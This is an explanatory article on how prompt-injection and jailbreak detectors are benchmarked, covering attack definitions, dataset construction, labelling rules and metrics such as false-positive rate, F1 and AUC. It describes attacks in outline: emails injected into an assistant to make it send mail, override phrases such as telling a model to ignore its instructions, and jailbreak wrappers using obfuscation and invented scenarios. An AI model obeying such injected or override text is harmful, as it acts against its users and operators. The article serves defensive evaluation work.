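# Benchmark suites for prompt-injection and jailbreak detectors, and the publication of their results

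## What do these detectors do, and what does a benchmark of them measure?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that answers text with text. Companies build LLMs into products that read mail, search the web and operate other software. Most of these products give the model its instructions and the data it works on in one string of text, so anyone who can add text to that string can try to insert their own instructions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), traces many of the security vulnerabilities in LLM applications to this mixing of data and instructions. A detector is a separate program that reads the text entering the model, or the model's answer, and labels it as an attack or as benign. Vendors and researchers also call it a guardrail, supervisor, safeguard or prompt guard. A benchmark suite for detectors consists of labelled test texts and the code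 that runs a detector on them and counts its errors.

Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant. When an employee asks for a summary of the ten latest messages, the software fetches them and passes them, along with the request, to a model that can also send email in the employee's name. Any stranger can email the employee and so put text into the model's input. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest that simulated this kind of assistant. The 839 participants wrote messages meant to make it send an email the user hadn't asked for, and the contest used several detectors to catch these attacks.

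### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text written to make a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the assistant. In an indirect injection, the text arrives in a document, a web page, the result of a tool or, here, an incoming message. The user is then innocent and, as NIST points out, often the one harmed.

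A jailbreak is a prompt that aims to make a model give an answer that its safety training would refuse. For example, an employee might disguise a request for weapon-building instructions as a scene from a novel. A stranger whose message makes the assistant forward last month's invoices has carried out an injection. A model would not normally refuse that request, since sending mail is the assistant's job. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two attacks by what they target. A jailbreak targets the model's safety training and may leave the application's own instructions alone. An injection subverts those instructions and need not involve the safety training.

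People use these terms inconsistently. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection and also includes cases where a user changes the model's behaviour by accident. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. The choice of definition affects measurement because a test set that follows OWASP's usage contains attacks that a narrower injection detector was not designed to catch.

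Some products nevertheless promise to catch both. Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* labelled each text as benign, an injection or a jailbreak. Its successor, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, has only two labels, benign and malicious, according to its model card. A text counts as malicious if it explicitly tries to override a model's existing instructions, whether or not the text is harmful or the attempt is likely to succeed. One classifier can look for both attacks because this definition covers both the employee who tells the assistant to forget its safety rules and the stranger who tells it to forget the summary. Meta dropped the separate injection label, which was supposed to cover any text that might make a model follow instructions unintentionally, because in practice it found this aim "too broad to be useful".

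The simplified definition excludes an injected message that reads like ordinary office mail and doesn't explicitly override anything. Jacob and colleagues have a different concern about merging the two attacks, which they list among the features of existing detectors that may cause unnecessary false alarms.

### Four kinds of detector

Whatever its internal design, a detector usually passes text it labels benign to the model unchanged and blocks text it labels malicious, triggering a refusal. Much of the appeal is that nobody has to retrain the model. A company can run the detector on the text its own application sends to the model, or the model's provider can run it for all customers. Jacob and colleagues consider the provider's task harder. A provider also handles a vast amount of ordinary chat, where users have little reason to inject anything against themselves, so nearly every injection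 alarm there is false.

The small fine-tuned classifier is the design that needs the least computing power to run. Developers make one by further training a compact language model on examples of attacks and benign text. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes, with 22 million and 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model; chat models have billions). It reads up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so the software has to split a long email into segments and scan each one. On a data-centre graphics chip, Meta measured about 92 milliseconds per scan for the larger version and 19 for the smaller. The classifier bases its label on a score. In Meta's developer documentation, a plain greeting scores 0.001 and a text that tells the model to ignore its instructions scores 1.000.

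A general language model can do the same work without special training. The operator writes a prompt that describes what to look for, adds the incoming message and asks the model for a verdict. The software must then extract a yes or a no from the model's text, which sometimes contains neither. Sometimes the model's provider blocks the request because the message being checked is itself objectionable. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, a benchmark of 33 detectors, count such a block as a verdict of "harmful" and exclude answers without a verdict from the calculation. Other choices would give different scores. The wording of the prompt is also part of the detector. Waibl and colleagues asked their general models about harm, and concede that asking about injection might have narrowed the gap between these models and the dedicated injection detectors.

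Other detectors examine what happens inside the model that reads the message instead of the message's wording. As an LLM processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. TaskTracker, one of the detectors in the mail contest, applies a linear probe, essentially a weighted sum, to the difference between the activations before and after the model processes the incoming messages. This gives a score for how likely it is that the model has drifted from the user's task. The method requires access to the model's internals. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) notes that this restricts it to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Providers could also apply it to their own closed models, but their customers could not.

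The last type, the hosted service, differs from the rest in how customers reach it and may contain any of the other designs. According to Microsoft's documentation for its service, Prompt Shields, the customer sends the user's prompt and a list of documents, and gets back "true" or "false" for the prompt and for each document. This suits a mail assistant, which can submit every incoming message as a document and get a separate answer for it. But the answer contains no score, so the customer cannot decide how suspicious a message must be before the service flags it. Abdelnabi and colleagues, who used Prompt Shields in their contest, describe it as a black box with a proprietary training set.

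A benchmark has to reduce these scores, labels, written answers and refusals to one yes or no per text. For a score, someone must choose a threshold above which the text counts as flagged. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, study the score and the decision separately. A detector may rank attacks above benign texts quite well on average and still work poorly as a filter, if many attacks score below the lowest threshold an operator can use without flagging too many benign texts. If a service returns only labels, a benchmark can test only its decisions.

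### Right and wrong verdicts

Every verdict has one of four outcomes. A hypothetical test of the mail assistant's detector uses 1,000 messages, of which 200 are attacks and 800 are benign.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 180 (caught) | 20 (missed) | 200 |
| Benign | 40 (false alarm) | 760 (correctly passed) | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 180 / 200 = 90 percent. Some sources instead give the miss rate, or false-negative rate, which is 10 percent here. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign texts that the detector flags, 40 / 800 = 5 percent. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are attacks, 180 / 220, or about 82 percent.

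Detection rate and FPR each use numbers from only one row of the table. Precision combines numbers from different rows, so it depends on the proportion of attacks in the test set. With 1,600 benign messages instead of 800, the same detector would raise about 80 false alarms, and its precision would fall to 180 / 260, or 69 percent.

A detection rate means very little on its own, because a program that flags every message catches every attack but makes the assistant useless. Raising the threshold moves messages from the left column to the right in both rows. The detector might then catch 150 attacks and raise only 8 false alarms, a detection rate of 75 percent at an FPR of 1 percent. Each such pair of rates is an operating point, and two detectors are comparable only at operating points that an operator would accept. Abdelnabi and colleagues calibrated the classifiers in their contest to keep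 the FPR below 5 percent, partly on 300 synthetic emails. Whether 5 percent is tolerable depends on the product. In the mail assistant, a false alarm may remove a customer's complaint from the summary, and the employee may never notice.

### Testing the detector or testing the model

A message that gets past the detector does damage only if the model then acts on it. In the mail contest, an attack succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the message, the detector missed it, and the model then called the mail tool with the right arguments. Researchers have built different benchmarks to measure whether a detector flags a message and how the model behaves.

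In their review of earlier work, Waibl and colleagues distinguish suites that test detectors from suites that test language models. The first group includes GuardBench, a collection of 40 safety datasets. The second includes HarmBench, JailbreakBench, SORRY-Bench and BIPIA, which test whether a model refuses unsafe requests, complies with jailbreaks or carries out injected instructions. People sometimes run the prompts from a model benchmark through a detector and report the share it flags. Waibl and colleagues consider this score unreliable because neither the prompts nor the scoring rules were designed for testing detectors.

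Many attack prompts of this sort are produced by a program that varies a prompt until one particular target model complies, so the prompts reflect that model's peculiarities. A detector may then score well because it recognises traces of one search method, or badly because the prompts exploit a quirk in a model it will never have to guard, and the percentage alone does not show the reason.

A model benchmark records whether the model complied, but a detector should flag an attempted jailbreak whether or not it would have worked on some model, so a test of detectors needs labels for the texts themselves. Some items in a model benchmark may also not be attacks of the kind the detector is meant to catch. Jacob and colleagues count a request for toxic content as benign if it contains no injection, because their detector isn't meant to address toxic content. Their detector would be right to pass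 a direct harmful request from a refusal test, but a score computed by running that test's prompts through the detector would count this as a miss. If the borrowed set contains no benign texts, the second row of the table is empty, and a program that flags everything gets the top score.

This argument applies more to borrowing a benchmark's scores than to borrowing its prompts. Waibl and colleagues drew on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench for their tests of harmful requests, but they assigned each item to their own categories and confirmed the fit by hand. Their caution also led them to leave out jailbreaks found by searching against a particular target and keep only typical patterns, so operators cannot use BELLS-O to learn how a detector copes with attackers who run such searches.

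A benchmark of models or agents can still provide evidence about a detector if the detector runs with the model or agent and the score is for the combination. Meta did this with AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for LLMs that use tools. It compared detectors at a setting that reduced the agent's usefulness by 3 percent, and reported that the larger Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2 percent of attacks, against 67.6 percent for the first version. Meta was testing its own product, and the figures could differ with another model behind the detector, since a model that ignores most injections leaves fewer successful attacks for the detector to prevent.

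### Why one test is not enough

NIST warns that an evaluation captures a system's weaknesses at one moment, and recommends continuous evaluation after release. Piet and colleagues measured how quickly a detector's results can become outdated. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign requests dated from February to December 2023, trained a detector on the first month, and did not update it afterward. Over the following nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent. They reconstructed part of the timeline from votes on a website where people shared jailbreaks, so the exact pace is uncertain. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or adapt to it. The miss rate would presumably rise faster against attackers who did adapt.

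Detectors change, often without a change of name. On a private Meta test set, at a false positive rate of 1 percent, the first Prompt Guard caught 21.2 percent of attacks and the larger version 2 model caught 97.5 percent, so a comparison that lists "Prompt Guard" without a version number is nearly useless. Some detectors may change every week. Piet and colleagues found that retraining a detector weekly on its own verdicts cut its miss rate from 4 to 0.3 percent, at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. By the time a score for such a detector is published, its operator has already replaced the version that was tested.

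The operator of the mail assistant may not control when a hosted detector changes. Between the two phases of their contest, in early 2025, Abdelnabi and colleagues moved to an updated version of the hosted classifier, refined the prompt of their LLM judge, and based the activation detector on newer models. These three entries kept their names even though each detector had changed.

Benign traffic also changes over time. People ask for different things as they learn what a model can do, which Piet and colleagues give as one reason for putting dates on benign requests as well as attacks. The traffic can also change within hours if a company turns on the mail assistant for its security team, whose members regularly send each other examples of attacks. The false-positive rate may then jump even though the detector hasn't changed.

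## How is a test set built, and who decides what counts as an attack?

To build a test like the one with 200 attacks and 800 benign messages, someone has to collect the messages and label each one as an attack or benign. Waibl and colleagues describe each step of this work for their benchmark, BELLS-O. Other groups have made different choices, and the choice of labelling rule can reverse the ranking of two detectors.

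### Where the attacks come from

The quickest way to get attacks is to download them. Researchers and hobbyists share collections on the website Hugging Face, and some of the largest come from games and contests in which players try to make a model break a rule. In *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025), the company HiddenLayer reviewed twelve public collections. It recommended four, advised caution with two and rejected six, five of which consist of contest data. Contest players all pursue a goal set by the organisers, which an attacker may not share. Many of the 602,000 entries from one contest, HackAPrompt, try to make the model print a single fixed phrase. HiddenLayer believes that concentrating on such data produces a detector for that phrase.

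HiddenLayer builds a detector itself, and it ends the review by recommending independent security companies such as HiddenLayer. Anyone can download the data and check HiddenLayer's descriptions of it. The ratings are its professional opinion, and they aren't quite consistent. HiddenLayer counts the missing labels against HackAPrompt, but two of the four recommended collections have no labels either. A contest can also have a realistic goal, as the mail-assistant contest did.

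Writing attacks by hand gives more control, but it is slow and the results reflect the writers' habits. Waibl and colleagues therefore mixed their sources. They started with harmful requests that use no jailbreak technique, 100 in each of 11 categories such as cyber offences and self-harm. In most categories they wrote 30 requests themselves, took 40 from existing safety datasets and had a language model generate 30. For harm to minors, they declined on ethical grounds to write any themselves and generated more instead.

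The generator was an "uncensored" variant of a Mistral model, meaning one that does not refuse harmful instructions. It first sorted the hand-written requests in a category into subtypes and wrote instructions for covering them. It then wrote new requests in batches of 15. Before each further batch, the software gave it a list of everything it had produced so far, with instructions not to repeat any of the ideas. This produced about 60 requests for most categories. Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from Anthropic, picked the best 40, and the researchers chose 30 of those by hand. They used Haiku because stricter models tend to refuse to rank such material.

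### From 720 requests to 6,406 jailbreak prompts

For the jailbreak set, Waibl and colleagues used 620 of the harmful requests and 100 harmless ones as base prompts. They left out all prompts from other datasets, because these were often too wordy or indirect to rewrite automatically, and hate speech, because most of it consists of statements, not requests. Software and language models then rewrote each base prompt using 13 techniques from three families. Obfuscation disguises the wording or characters of a request. Psychological techniques place the request in an invented situation that seems to justify an answer, and manipulation techniques put it among harmless questions and answers.

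| Family | Techniques | Versions of each base prompt | Prompts in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and symbol obfuscation | 6 | 6 | 4,246 |
| Cognitive and psychological hacking | 5 | 1 | 720 |
| Semantic and structural manipulation | 2 | 2 | 1,440 |
| Total | 13 | 9 | 6,406 |

Nine versions of each of the 720 prompts would make 6,480. One obfuscation technique relies on translation, and 74 translations were dropped because they still failed the quality check after five attempts. That leaves 5,507 harmful and 899 benign prompts.

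The five psychological techniques share one version of each base prompt because a language model has to write a new scenario every time, which is expensive. Obfuscation therefore makes up two thirds of the set and the psychological techniques 11 percent, so an average over all 6,406 prompts depends partly on how expensive each kind of attack was to make. A detector that recognises disguised characters but misses invented scenarios gets a better average than it would if the three families had equal weight. Neither weighting is based on real attack traffic. Results for each technique are more informative than the average.

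The set is also less varied than its size suggests, since it contains only 720 different requests. A second set is even less varied for its size. Waibl and colleagues built it with BET, an existing tool that combines attack techniques. They applied 843 combinations to ten harmful requests and one benign request and obtained 9,069 prompts. All 836 benign prompts contain the same sentence, so a detector prone to flagging that sentence could raise hundreds of false alarms for that reason alone.

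### Benign texts and hard negatives

The false-positive rate depends on which benign texts the builders choose. BELLS-O has 300 plain benign requests, 200 from an existing dataset and 100 written by hand. All are clearly harmless, because Waibl and colleagues excluded borderline requests. They expect that including them would raise the false-positive rates of all kinds of detector, but they did not measure this.

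Some test sets contain only attacks, and others contain only benign texts. *JavelinGuard* (Datta and Rajasekar, 2025), a paper from a company that builds detectors, lists the composition of nine sets. One consists of 6,690 attack prompts. Four contain only safe prompts, and in another, ToxicChat, 2 percent of 10,165 prompts are harmful. A suite has to combine such sets to measure both how often a detector catches attacks and how often it wrongly flags benign texts.

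Even a large sample of ordinary text may contain few cases that a detector is likely to get wrong. Builders therefore add hard negatives, which are harmless texts containing words that are common in injections, to find out whether a detector reacts to individual words. An example is a colleague's email to the mail assistant's user that reads, "Please ignore my previous email, the meeting is at three."

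Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a set of 339 hard negatives called NotInject. They began with a collection of injections and a collection of ordinary prompts, and ranked the words in each by frequency. For every word *w* they calculated

Δr(*w*) = R_b(*w*) − R_m(*w*),

where R_b is the word's rank in the benign collection and R_m its rank in the malicious one. A word in 4,000th place among benign prompts and 50th place among injections would get 3,950, which makes it a candidate for a trigger word. Li and Liu then asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, whether each candidate was especially frequent in malicious prompts. Three people with security expertise scored the words that remained, and 113 words made the final list.

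GPT-4o-mini next wrote 113 harmless sentences with one of these trigger words, 113 with two and 113 with three. The model checked the sentences for hidden injections, and people reviewed them again. They cover everyday questions, programming and fiction, and some are in languages other than English.

Li and Liu tested several detectors on NotInject, on other benign texts and on attacks. They report accuracy, which on a set of only benign texts is 100 percent minus the false-positive rate. The table converts their figures into the rates used so far.

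| Detector | FPR on other benign texts | FPR on NotInject | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 73.2% | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 0.3% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 14.3% | 12.7% | 77.4% |

Prompt Guard flagged 336 of the 339 sentences, but it also flagged almost three quarters of the other benign texts, which suggests that trigger words were not the only problem. The effect of trigger words is clearer in ProtectAIv2, an open classifier from the company Protect AI, whose false-positive rate tripled on sentences containing them. Li and Liu describe its accuracy of 57 percent as close to random guessing, which is misleading because the set contains no attacks and a program that never flags anything would score 100 percent. Llama Guard 3, which Meta built to detect harmful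 content, comes close to that score on NotInject but misses most of the attacks, so hard negatives are useful only alongside a test of detection.

More recent detectors raise far fewer false alarms on the same sentences, according to figures in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026). IBM's Granite detector flagged 1.8 percent of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.6 percent of those with three, or 2 and 12 out of 113. Llama Guard 4 flagged none of the sentences with one or two trigger words, and 3 of those with three. However, these detectors mainly look for harmful content, so they would be expected to let through a polite sentence about ignoring an email. Their results don't show that small injection classifiers have improved. Li and Liu also warn that NotInject could understate false alarms in specialised fields such as healthcare and finance.

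### When a language model writes the test

A detector may be better at judging text from a related language model than text by people. Waibl and colleagues first tested detectors on the plain harmful requests. Ministral 3B, a small general model from Mistral that they had prompted to act as a detector, caught about 97 percent of them, far more than any other detector. They found this suspicious because a Mistral model had written 380 of the 1,100 requests. They attributed the result to a fingerprint, a statistical regularity in a model's writing that a related model can pick up.

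Waibl and colleagues trained another model to turn Mistral's phrasing back into something closer to human phrasing. They collected about 7,000 prompts written by people and had the Mistral model paraphrase each one in three styles. They discarded paraphrases that were nearly identical to the original or had drifted too far from its meaning. The second model, which was not one of the detectors under test, learned to recover the original from the paraphrase. They ran the 380 generated requests through this model and repeated the evaluation. Ministral 3B's score fell to about 94 percent, and no other detector's score changed materially.

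Three percent of 1,100 requests is 33, and the whole change must have come from the 380 rewritten requests, so Ministral's detection rate on those fell by roughly nine percentage points. If the rewriting had only made the requests harder to understand, other detectors should have lost points too. This is the best evidence for a fingerprint, but it comes from one model and an early version of the evaluation. The rewritten requests are also often clumsy, and a small general model might handle clumsy English worse than a specialised classifier does.

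Waibl and colleagues did not use an independent test for the fingerprint, before or after the rewriting. They compared each detector's results on generated requests with its results on the rest of the final set. The generated requests were easier for 20 of 24 detectors, with a median difference of 2.8 points. The four detectors based on Mistral models had differences of 1.2 to 4.9 points, and several unrelated models had larger ones. Each difference is uncertain by about 3 to 6 points, so the comparison could easily miss a small remaining advantage for the Mistral family.

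NotInject raises a similar question about InjecGuard, a detector that Li and Liu also developed. They did not train it on NotInject, but to reduce false alarms they added 1,000 benign texts to its training data. GPT-4o-mini wrote these texts, like those in NotInject, around one, two or three chosen words. After retraining, InjecGuard's false-positive rate fell from 35.7 to 12.7 percent on NotInject, but only from 18.6 to 14.3 percent on benign texts from other sources. Some of the gain on NotInject may therefore come from familiarity with GPT-4o-mini's style. Testing on hard negatives written by people would help to show how much.

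### Duplicates, labels and review

Contest players often submit slight variations of a prompt that nearly worked. If fifty copies of one attack end up in a test set, a detector that catches one will probably get credit for all fifty. Identical texts are easy to remove. To remove reworded duplicates from BELLS-O's generated requests, Waibl and colleagues also had Claude Haiku group requests that shared a core idea, and kept one from each group. Public collections can also overlap. Of the sets that HiddenLayer rejected, one is a repackaged version of HackAPrompt and another merges several existing collections. A builder who combines overlapping collections may count the same attacks repeatedly, or test a detector on texts from its own training data.

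The labels need checking too. Two of BELLS-O's authors approved every plain request and discussed their disagreements. Each jailbreak prompt takes its label from its base prompt, so nobody had to judge 6,406 texts separately. Waibl and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent reviewers whose agreement they could measure.

Labels in public collections can be much worse. HiddenLayer found that many prompts labelled benign in a collection of 535,000 should not have been. It also objects to collections that count requests for toxic or politically biased text as attacks even when the requests use no attack technique. According to its review, most of the injections in a widely used set of 662 prompts from the company deepset aim to provoke politically biased speech. When Waibl and colleagues ran the larger Llama Prompt Guard 2 on this set, it caught 22.8 percent of the attacks, compared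 with 93.5 percent in another injection collection. What the compilers counted as an injection may explain part of this gap.

To check its ratings, HiddenLayer sent prompts from four of the collections to three language models and counted how often the models refused to answer. The models refused HackAPrompt's entries less often than attacks from the better-rated sets, which HiddenLayer took as confirmation that these entries are weak. But as the company points out, a model also doesn't refuse when an attack succeeds, so a low refusal rate can mean that the attacks are weak or very effective. Waibl and colleagues hold that a detector should flag jailbreaks whether or not they work. If so, weak attacks still belong in the test set.

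### Harmful intent or adversarial form

Reviewers who follow different rules can disagree about a label however carefully they review the prompt. Suppose an employee uses a jailbreak copied from the internet to tell a model to forget its restrictions, and asks for a bread recipe in the same prompt. Waibl and colleagues label such a prompt benign because they test for harmful intent. Under Meta's definition for Prompt Guard 2, it is an attack because it contains an explicit attempt to override the model's instructions.

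Datta and Rajasekar found a similar case in WildGuardTest, a public test set. A prompt asks for help translating a historical novel for a class assignment and tells the model to override all previous requests. The set labels it a jailbreak. Datta and Rajasekar call this a mistake and built their own test set partly to avoid such labels. However, the label is correct if prompts are classified by their adversarial form.

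Whether a test counts every prompt in a jailbreak wrapper as an attack, or only harmful requests, can decide which detector scores higher. For example, a test might contain 100 harmful requests in a jailbreak wrapper, 100 harmless requests in the same kind of wrapper and 100 plain harmless requests. Detector A flags any prompt with the wrapper, and Detector B flags only harmful requests.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
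|---|---|---|
| Flags among 100 wrapped harmful requests | 90 | 90 |
| Flags among 100 wrapped harmless requests | 90 | 10 |
| Flags among 100 plain harmless requests | 2 | 2 |
| **Labels by intent:** detection rate | 90% | 90% |
| **Labels by intent:** FPR | 46% | 6% |
| **Labels by form:** detection rate | 90% | 50% |
| **Labels by form:** FPR | 2% | 2% |

The same verdicts produce different scores depending on how the prompts are labeled. If prompts are labeled by intent, the two detectors catch the same share of attacks, but A flags 92 of the 200 benign prompts and B only 12. If they are labeled by form, the detectors have equal false-positive rates, but B misses half the attacks.

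The argument for labelling prompts by intent is that a request for a bread recipe is harmless, however strangely it is worded. Many people use role play and elaborate instructions for innocent purposes, and blocking their prompts makes a product worse without making it safer. Labels based on intent also show which detectors recognise only the jailbreak wrapper and not the request inside it. In BELLS-O, the median false-positive rate on harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers was 50.4 percent for dedicated detectors and 14.2 percent for general language models.

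That comparison favours the general models, because they were instructed to look for harm, which also determined the labels, whereas the dedicated detectors were built to find attacks. Even the general models often disagreed with the labels when the wrapper was blatantly an attack. For one obfuscation technique, whose wrapper can include orders to disregard safety training, they flagged a median of 43.5 percent of the harmless requests. These false alarms may not matter much in practice, since few people encode a harmless request before sending it.

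Supporters of labelling by form can reply that an attacker may test a wrapper with a harmless question before using it for a harmful one, and that an operator would want to know about the test. Their case is stronger for prompt injection because, as HiddenLayer notes, an injected action may be ordinary in itself and harmful only in a particular application. A labeller who reads "forward last month's invoices to this address" cannot tell from the text alone whether the user's accountant or a thief wrote it. An attempt to override the assistant's instructions is at least visible in the text, and there is rarely a good reason for one in an incoming email.

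Labeling by intent is therefore more sensible for a public chatbot whose users write their own prompts, while labeling by form is more sensible for messages and documents from strangers. A test set could support both rules if its builders stored two labels for each text, one for the request and one for the wrapper. BELLS-O's jailbreak set already has most of the information this requires, because each prompt comes from a known base prompt and a known technique. But every prompt in it has a wrapper, so all 6,406 would be attacks under the form rule, and measuring a false-positive rate would require adding benign texts without wrappers.

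## Which numbers should a suite report?

Once every text has a label, a suite can run a detector on the whole set and summarize its verdicts in a few numbers. The four outcomes in the mail assistant's test have standard names. The 180 caught attacks are true positives (TP), the 20 missed attacks are false negatives (FN), the 40 false alarms are false positives (FP), and the 760 benign messages that passed are true negatives (TN).

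| Number | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | How closely do the flags match the attacks in this test set? |
| AUC | Chance that a random attack scores higher than a random benign text (a tie counts half) | How well do the scores rank attacks above benign texts, over all thresholds? |
| Detection rate at a fixed FPR | Share of attacks scoring above *t*, where *t* is the score that only, say, 1% of benign texts exceed | How many attacks can an operator catch within a given limit on false alarms? |
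| Accuracy on a benign-only set | TN / (TN + FP) = 1 − FPR | How often does the detector leave harmless texts of this kind alone? |
| Latency percentile, such as p95 | Time within which 95% of checks finish | How long do users wait in the slower cases? |
| Cost per 1,000 prompts | 1,000 × cost of a test run / prompts in the run | What will the checks cost at a given volume? |

In the mail assistant's test, F1 is 360 / 420, or about 86 percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two, and excellent recall cannot make up for poor precision. On a set without attacks, recall and AUC are undefined and F1 is uninformative, so suites report plain accuracy, which some sources call over-defence accuracy.

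### F1 changes with the share of attacks

F1 looks like a complete summary because misses and false alarms both lower it. But because it includes precision, it too changes with the share of attacks, *p*. A program that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of *p*, so for this program

F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*).

When 20 percent of texts are attacks, as with the mail assistant, flagging everything gives an F1 of 33 percent. *GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own detector on 12,111 texts from 16 public datasets, reports 84.44 percent for the same baseline. Solving the formula for *p* gives 0.8444 / (2 − 0.8444), or about 0.73, so almost three quarters of the test texts are attacks. A detector with an F1 in the low eighties on this set would do worse than flagging everything. A set containing only attacks inflates F1 further because precision is always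 100 percent, and a detector that misses half the attacks still gets an F1 of 67 percent.

Real traffic usually contains far fewer attacks. If *D* is the detection rate, then

precision = *p* × *D* / (*p* × *D* + (1 − *p*) × FPR).

Goehausen and Sousa report results at two thresholds, one that limits the FPR to 1 percent and one that maximises F1. The table applies both thresholds to a hypothetical million texts, 1,000 of which are attacks.

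| | FPR limited to 1% | F1 maximised |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 95.4% | 98.9% |
| FPR | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| **F1 on the test set** | 97.4% | 98.7% |
| Attacks caught, of 1,000 | 954 | 989 |
| False alarms, of 999,000 benign texts | 9,990 | 41,958 |
| Precision in this traffic | 8.7% | 2.3% |
| **F1 in this traffic** | 16% | 4.5% |

The looser threshold has a better F1 than the stricter one on the test set but a worse F1 in traffic, where it catches 35 more attacks and raises about 32,000 more false alarms. Even at the stricter threshold, about ten of every eleven flags are false alarms.

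One attack in 1,000 is an assumption, and an operator may not know the true share. A suite that reports the detection rate and the FPR lets each operator calculate precision for their own traffic, provided the two rates hold for that traffic. By the same formula, a detector that catches 95.4 percent of attacks needs an FPR of about 0.1 percent for half of its flags in the example to be real attacks.

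### A high AUC can hide a useless filter

AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which shows the detection rate at every FPR from 0 to 100 percent. It does not depend on the share of attacks, and the tester does not have to choose a threshold, which is convenient when vendors have chosen very different ones. However, 95 percent of the curve's width lies above an FPR of 5 percent, where few operators would run a filter.

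Suppose a detector scores every attack above 92 percent of benign texts and below the other 8 percent, which gives it an AUC of 0.92. At an FPR of 5 percent it catches no attacks, because the threshold is above all their scores. A second detector scores half of the attacks above every benign text and cannot tell the other half from benign texts. Its AUC is only 0.75, but it catches about half the attacks at an FPR of 1 percent.

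Jacob and colleagues applied this concern to prompt-injection detectors in January 2025. They proposed fixing the FPR, at levels from 1 percent down to 0.05 percent, and then comparing detection rates. As far as they knew, nobody had done this for such detectors before. Their evaluation set has about 24,000 texts, including chat requests, ordinary application inputs and inputs with injections. They also trained a detector on 20,000 texts from other datasets. Both the benchmark and the detector are called PromptShield.

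| Detector | AUC | Detection at 1% FPR | at 0.5% | at 0.1% | at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Fmops | 0.754 | 13.0% | 8.4% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0% | not reachable |
| PromptShield, 184 million parameters | 0.976 | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% | not reachable |
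| PromptShield, 8 billion parameters | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

Among the older detectors, Prompt Guard has by far the best AUC, but InjecGuard catches more attacks at an FPR of 1 percent. Jacob and colleagues conclude that InjecGuard is better at low FPRs, although in their results Prompt Guard leads at 0.1 percent and InjecGuard leads again at 0.05 percent. A published result should therefore state the exact FPR, since "low FPR" is too vague.

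Jacob and colleagues entered 0 percent where the table says "not reachable". A detector may give its highest score to so many benign texts that no usable threshold brings the FPR down to the target. An operator who needs that FPR cannot use the detector. Prompt Guard's scores are also crowded near the top. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it caught 22.8 percent of attacks with an FPR of 2.9 percent. To get the FPR near 1 percent, Jacob and colleagues had to raise the threshold to 0.99988, and detection fell to 12.8 percent. Meta had reported 71 percent detection at the same FPR on its own test.

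The new detector outperforms the others partly because its training data included injections made by the same techniques as those in the evaluation set, though with different wording and source texts. But the problem with AUC also appears among versions of PromptShield that share the same training data. A version with 751 million parameters had a higher AUC than one with 223 million (0.985 against 0.971), but caught fewer attacks at an FPR of 1 percent (55.6 percent against 70.7 percent). Near the top of the AUC scale, a small increase can accompany a large improvement in detection. When Jacob and colleagues increased the training data from 1,000 to 20,000 texts, the largest model's AUC rose only from 0.981 to 0.998, while its detection rate at the same FPR rose from 62.0 to 94.8 percent.

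### Different measures pick different winners

Akinrele and Gowda tested whether one kind of detector would score best on every test set and every measure. They trained detectors on 694 texts from three public collections, then tested them on other texts from those collections and on three outside sets. One outside set pairs harmful requests with everyday instructions, another pairs injections with NotInject's hard negatives, and the largest (3,986 texts) comes from the Qualifire injection benchmark. They repeated the training with three random splits of the data and averaged the results.

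Akinrele and Gowda tested detectors ranging from a simple model based on weighted word counts to RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two compact language models they fine-tuned as classifiers. Some versions added hand-written rules that look for signs such as an attempt to override instructions. They chose each threshold to maximise macro-F1 on a separate validation set. Macro-F1 here is the average of two F1 scores, one for detecting attacks and one for identifying benign texts. They also measured detection at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1 percent.

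| Test set | Best macro-F1 | Its detection at 1% FPR | Best detection at 1% FPR | Its macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collections as the training data | RoBERTa + rules, 0.954 | 56.3% | DeBERTa, 74.4% | 0.935 |
| Harmful requests and everyday instructions | DeBERTa, 0.753 | 33.7% | RoBERTa + rules, 45.6% | 0.750 |
| Injections and NotInject | Word counts, 0.808 | 23.2% | DeBERTa, 35.2% | 0.731 |
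| Qualifire | Text embeddings + rules, 0.730 | 6.3% | RoBERTa + rules, 11.8% | 0.637 |

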